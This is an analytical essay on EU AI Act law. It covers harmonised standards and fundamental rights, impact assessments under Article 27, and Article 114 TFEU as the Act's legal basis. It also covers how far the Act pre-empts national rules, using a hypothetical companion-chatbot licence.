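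Gornet and Maxwell cite COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It was unfair to Black defendants by one measure of fairness and fair by another, and many such measures cannot all be satisfied at once. Choosing between them is a decision about equality, which they conclude belongs to lawmakers, regulators and judges. Setting a threshold would mean deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. They therefore argue that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights.

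The presumption of conformity is also legally limited to the requirements of the AI Act. A judge applying the equality directive could treat the bank's use of a certified system as evidence of care, but would still have to decide whether the disadvantage was justified.

Standards can still help. Gornet and Maxwell want them to define the measures, set out how to run a test or an impact assessment, and require companies to disclose the results in a comparable form. A standard could go further than they propose and require a provider to look for a less harmful design, and record what it found, if one group's error rate is 50% higher than another's. This would set a threshold for investigation without declaring any level of discrimination lawful, and it would give courts a better record to work from.

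Whoever writes the standards will influence rights, and industry supplies most of the experts. Gornet and Maxwell add that about a third of CEN's publications and nearly three-quarters of CENELEC's come from international bodies, where the European consumer organisation ANEC has no official right to participate. The Commission can reject a weak standard, including one that neglects fundamental rights, and write its own specifications, but it has limited staff and expertise to check standards.

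The public also has to be able to read the standards. Standards bodies usually charge for them, although the Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations won access to four of them because the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Gornet and Maxwell note that the judgment left unclear whether the EU must publish all such standards or only provide them on request. Davies and Van Waeyenberge, in their article in the same journal, treat this transparency as a matter of the rule of law. In the credit case, a woman who distrusts the score can hardly challenge how the provider tested it if she has to buy the test method first.

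### Impact assessments and what companies do now

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to a rights-based tool. The bank must complete one before it first uses the credit score. The assessment must describe how the bank will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they may suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The bank then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

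The bank does not have to wait for approval. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) treats the assessment as one of the few places where the Act addresses rights, and argues that "the obligations that bite hardest are those you can audit", such as technical documentation and quality systems. It also criticises the fact that no authority can simply forbid a company to deploy a system. That is true of high-risk systems before they go into use, but afterwards the market surveillance authority can act even against a compliant system if it endangers fundamental rights.

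None of the providers or deployers interviewed for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical faults and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. The study, published in December 2025, covers AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It is based mainly on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. In its press release, FRA (2025) adds that providers generally know about risks to privacy and non-discrimination, but that many overlook the wider effects on rights. Such providers might well notice the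 gap between men and women in the credit score without considering whether a rejected applicant can contest the result.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but interviewees who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider could call this a "preparatory" task and claim the exemption, although an uncorrected error might lead to the person being refused asylum. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the exemption narrowly and, if providers abuse it, to delete some of its conditions.

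The sample is small, and the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the duties applied, so the findings cannot show that the Act has failed. Several interviewees expected it to help them build better systems. But the findings fit Almada and Petit's point about habit, since companies assessed the risks they already had procedures for. The findings also make practical proposals like Ho-Dac's more urgent, because a duty to assess risks to rights achieves little if nobody knows how to do it. When the report came out, the Commission's AI Office was preparing a template for the assessment with FRA's help.

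### Who has taken up the two articles

Almada and Petit's argument circulated as a working paper well before the journal published it, and readers have downloaded that version more than 4,400 times. Kaminski and Selbst cite the 2025 article when they argue that the Act imports the values and institutions of product safety. They also thank Almada and Petit for comments on their draft, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Almada relies on the article for the view that the Act hands much of its regulatory power to standards bodies. Ho-Dac's article came out eight months after Almada and Petit's and has had less time to attract replies.

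*The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* also cites the article and examines the same tension in terms of the EU's power to legislate.

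## What does Article 114 let the EU do, and what does it stop Member States from doing?

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones if that makes the internal market work better. The common rules may also protect health, safety or fundamental rights. They pre-empt national laws on the matters they cover. This pre-emption is fairly clear for the sale of high-risk AI systems. It is much less clear for the many systems on which the AI Act imposes few or no duties, which are the subject of the Common Market Law Review's 2026 article.

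### The Court's test for Article 114

The EU may legislate only where a treaty article gives it the power, and no treaty article mentions AI. Article 114 can still cover AI because it grants power for a purpose, improving the internal market, rather than over a particular subject. Branka Marusvić of Stockholm University, in *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights*, recalls the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill's worry that such an open-ended power encourages "competence creep", in which the EU gradually takes over more subjects.

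A 1998 directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul it. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court of Justice (2000) set the outer limit of Article 114, which then had a different number, by refusing to treat it as "a general power to regulate the internal market". Germany won because the directive removed neither obstacles to trade nor distortions of competition, according to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament*. Banning advertisements on café ashtrays, for instance, did not make it easier to trade ashtrays. The directive also let Member States block products that complied with it. This second defect shows why Article 114 and pre-emption go together, because a law does little for the internal market if every country can still turn compliant products away.

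The judgment still allows the EU to legislate against obstacles that do not exist yet, provided that they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them. The EU may adopt such a law even if public health is a decisive reason for doing so.

Later judgments made the test easier to pass. In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile operators challenged an EU regulation that capped the price of calls made abroad. The Court of Justice upheld it, partly because governments were under pressure to lower prices and would probably have done so in different ways. In a 2015 case on seal products, as Marusvić notes, the Court held that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation behind it and need not name the countries whose rules cause the problem. In *Philip Morris* (2016), the Court accepted Article 114 as the basis for an entire tobacco directive, including its ban on menthol cigarettes. Member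 States could still add packaging rules on points the directive did not harmonise, according to the case note *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*.

### Does the AI Act pass the test?

The AI Act probably meets the conditions for using Article 114. According to Recital 3, certain Member States had "already explored" national rules, and diverging rules could fragment the market. That is thin evidence, but the seal case does not require much more. A company selling one hiring tool across the EU would obviously have trouble if each Member State required a different bias test.

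Some duties on deployers look more vulnerable. If a city council writes its own software to help decide who gets housing benefit, nothing crosses a border, so making the council assess the software's impact on fundamental rights helps trade about as little as the ashtray ban did. But in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), a data protection case about the salaries of Austrian officials, the Court held that a law based on this article need not have a link with trade in every situation it covers.

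Marusvić is less confident. The EU may not use Article 114 if a law's real purpose is something else and harmonisation is incidental, and Recital 6 of the Act gives fundamental rights a central place. Marusvić answers that the Act builds a "common regulated market", in which protecting rights is part of the market's design. This idea develops Bernard's distinction, published in the Common Market Law Review in 1996, between creating a market and creating common rules for an existing one. In Marusvić's view, the AI Act does both, although this may strain the limits of Article 114.

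The theory describes the Act well, but the Act's legal basis may not depend on it. Since *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court has accepted that another public interest can be decisive as long as the law also genuinely improves how the internal market works.

### Article 16 and the police

A few of the Act's rules have a second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU protect people when companies or public authorities process their personal data. These rules limit three police uses of AI: remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), sorting people by biometric data, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime.

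In 2022 the Council Legal Service, which advises the national governments in the Council, considered whether the Act also needed a treaty article on policing as a legal basis. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes its opinion at length. The lawyers thought it was not enough that police forces would be among the users of AI, because the proposal followed "an internal market logic", with certification and CE marks, and none of its stated aims concerned public security. They concluded that Article 114 was the only appropriate basis for the rules on high-risk systems, including those that police and courts use. The limits on biometric data were also meant to protect personal data. That aim was neither secondary to the market aim nor separable from it, so the Act needed Article 16 as well.

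The opinion was advisory, but the final Act follows it. The choice of legal basis matters in practice because Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs in policing and criminal justice. Under Recitals 40 and 41, the Article 16 rules on police use do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it takes part in the relevant cooperation. The high-risk rules bind both countries.

Recital 3 of the AI Act limits the use of Article 16 as a legal basis to the Act's rules on personal data in certain law-enforcement uses of AI. Marusvić therefore reads too much into the addition of Article 16 by taking it as a sign that Article 114 cannot balance rights and product safety by itself.

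### The 2026 article on lost national powers

The internal market is a shared competence, so Member States may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. If EU rules set only minimum requirements, a country can impose stricter ones. Under maximum harmonisation, the EU rules are also the strictest a country may impose. National courts must set aside stricter national rules on the same matters, and the country must admit products that comply with the EU rules.

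According to the abstract of *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, the Act occupies almost the whole field of AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. It therefore deregulates far more than it regulates, which the abstract calls a "constitutional oddity". The article criticises the "legal imagination" of lawyers and politicians, their shared picture of what a law is and does, rather than harmonisation itself. In its view, they concentrate on the Act's detailed requirements, when the Act's real purpose is to stop national rules from fragmenting the market at a time of growing geopolitical tension.

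The journal's pre-publication page doesn't list an author or page numbers. The author is almost certainly Michèle Finck, who holds the chair in law and AI at Tübingen. University of Tübingen's *Publications* lists a 2026 article by Finck in the same journal on the Act and "Member State Competence", under a different title, and the university's *News* announces a pre-print of it. Finck has also written a commentary on the whole Act. In July 2026 Finck became an independent expert on the Scientific Panel that supports the Commission's AI Office, according to University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026).

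In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) had already pointed out the same mismatch in the Commission's proposal. EU product laws usually vary how strictly products are checked, and they rarely harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements. The draft covered all AI systems but placed nearly all its duties on a few. In their view, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would therefore have needed the Commission's approval. They described a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems and everything else, and warned that the Act might deregulate more than it raised standards.

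Two later changes make the mismatch smaller. The final definition of an AI system leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act occupies a smaller field than the draft did. The chapter on general-purpose models also places duties on the companies whose models underlie many applications that carry few duties themselves. The Digital Omnibus widens the mismatch for now, because it postponed the Annex III duties without letting Member States regulate the subject in the meantime.

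### A licence for companion chatbots

Suppose a Member State passes a law in 2027 that requires a health ministry licence to offer companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. The ministry grants a licence only if a psychologist has tested the chatbot with teenagers. An Irish company is fined for offering its chatbot online without a licence and argues in court that the AI Act pre-empts the law.

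| Step | Likely answer | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot an AI system under the Act? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Act impose duties on it? | A few: users must know that it is a machine, and it must not manipulate them in seriously harmful ways | Yes, but it would be high-risk if it inferred emotions from users' voices or faces |
| Does the Act rule out extra national conditions for selling it? | Probably | No, a court would have to decide |
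| Does an exception in the Act save the licence? | No | Yes |
| Can the Commission approve the licence under Article 114(5)? | No | Yes |
| Does other EU law rule out the licence? | Yes | Largely |

The company's best argument is Recital 1, which says that the Act prevents Member States from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. Article 1 also refers to harmonised rules for AI systems in general. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems below the high-risk tier, which suggests that the legislature considered these systems and chose not to burden them further.

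The government would reply that recitals are not binding. EU product laws normally contain an article that forbids Member States to obstruct compliant products. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, has one, but the AI Act does not. The government could also rely on *Philip Morris*. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, the tobacco companies claimed that the directive was unlawful because it let Member States go further than the common rules. The Court rejected that claim by reading the directive as harmonising only some aspects of packaging, which it could do because the directive referred to "certain aspects" and expressly allowed further national rules. The AI Act has no such general clause, so the company would probably win this point, though the missing article makes that less certain than Recital 1 suggests.

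The two main exceptions do not help the government. Article 2(11) allows national rules that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI. A country could therefore ban employers from making stressed staff confide in a companion chatbot, but it could not use this exception to protect teenagers at home. Article 5(5) allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification. The company would argue that the legislature wrote exceptions where it wanted them, but both exceptions have other explanations, which weakens this argument. Article 114(2) TFEU already excludes employees' rights from Article 114, and the biometric rules for the police are based on Article 16 TFEU.

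The treaty also lets countries ask for permission to depart from common rules. Under Article 114(4), a country may keep an existing stricter rule for reasons such as public health or public morality if the Commission approves, normally within six months. That would help only if the licence predated the Act. For new rules, Article 114(5) requires new scientific evidence on the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that country. Loneliness among teenagers meets neither condition. The government could raise a public health problem with the Commission, but the remedy would have to come from the EU.

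Even if the government won on the AI Act, it would probably lose the case. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids Member States to require prior authorisation specifically for online services. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court added that a country may not impose general duties on a whole category of online services based in other Member States. National parliaments therefore had little power over foreign chatbots even before the AI Act. This weakens the claim in *Legal Imaginations*, at least for online services, because Member States had little such power for the Act to remove. The Act makes more difference for AI that is not provided as an online service, such as software inside a household robot.

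Real national laws tend to be more cautious than this one. Italy's 2025 law on AI requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI, but states that it adds no obligations to those in the AI Act. These two provisions are hard to reconcile if the consent rule obliges companies to check ages.

### National rules on the use of AI

Pre-emption is harder to establish for rules on using AI than for rules on selling it, because earlier EU product laws imposed hardly any duties on users. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that France might have to set aside its rules on how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms. The final Act removes most of that worry, since Article 50(6) preserves national transparency duties on deployers. Article 26 similarly allows other national duties on deployers of high-risk systems.

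Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights is only a minimum for public bodies. National authorities may examine a system more rigorously before they use it, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised. This division is sensible because a national rule that forces a provider to redesign its system splits the market, while a city that studies a welfare system more closely than the Act requires leaves the provider free to sell it elsewhere in the country.

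National limits on private use of lower-risk systems are still open to challenge under EU law. If a country banned landlords from ranking tenants with AI, neither Article 26 nor the exception for workers would protect the ban. A court might still uphold it by reading the Act as partial harmonisation, but the ordinary law on free movement would then apply. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Court of Justice has treated limits on the use of a product as barriers to trade if they strongly discourage people from buying it. The country would have to show that its ban was a proportionate way to protect tenants.

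### The Charter in national administration

The Act also affects how Member States exercise the powers they keep. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds them only when they implement EU law. In *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Melanie Fink argues that the Act will bring the Charter into areas of administration that national law has so far governed.

In Fink's example, an authority uses AI to estimate which students are likely to commit student loan fraud. It then inspects their homes and may demand the money back. Student loans are largely a matter for national law, but the Act requires the authority to assess the system's impact on rights, have a person oversee it and explain the system's role in the decision. When the authority gives that explanation, it must also respect EU principles such as the right to be heard and the right to an effective remedy. If national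 law offers no way to challenge a poor explanation, the Member State may have to create a way to do so.

According to Fink, the Act brings a public body's use of AI under the Charter only if a specific provision regulates that use in a significant way. Most of the Act's duties concern procedure, so whether the home inspections violated the students' privacy would probably remain a question for national law. Applying the Charter will also make little practical difference in countries whose own law already gives people the same protection. But the Court of Justice would make the final decision on matters that national constitutional courts used to decide.

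Combined with the argument in *Legal Imaginations*, this means that private uses of some AI systems may escape both new national restrictions and new EU safeguards, because the Act does not bring in the Charter where it sets no specific duty for a system. Existing laws on data protection and discrimination still apply.

### Replies and court cases

*Legal Imaginations* is too recent to have drawn much response. A related book chapter from July, Oręziak's *Regulating the Future* (2026), examines the Act's legal basis in the treaties and what equality among the Member States requires of AI regulation.

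*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two references to the Court of Justice as probably the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. One is the Bulgarian case about phone bills. Both concern the right to an explanation in Article 86, not the Act's legal basis or its effect on national powers, and Smith thinks neither can succeed under that article yet.

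Governments had about two months after publication to challenge the Act directly, so a dispute over Article 114 would now normally have to start in a national court. The most likely claimant is a company fined under a country's own AI law.
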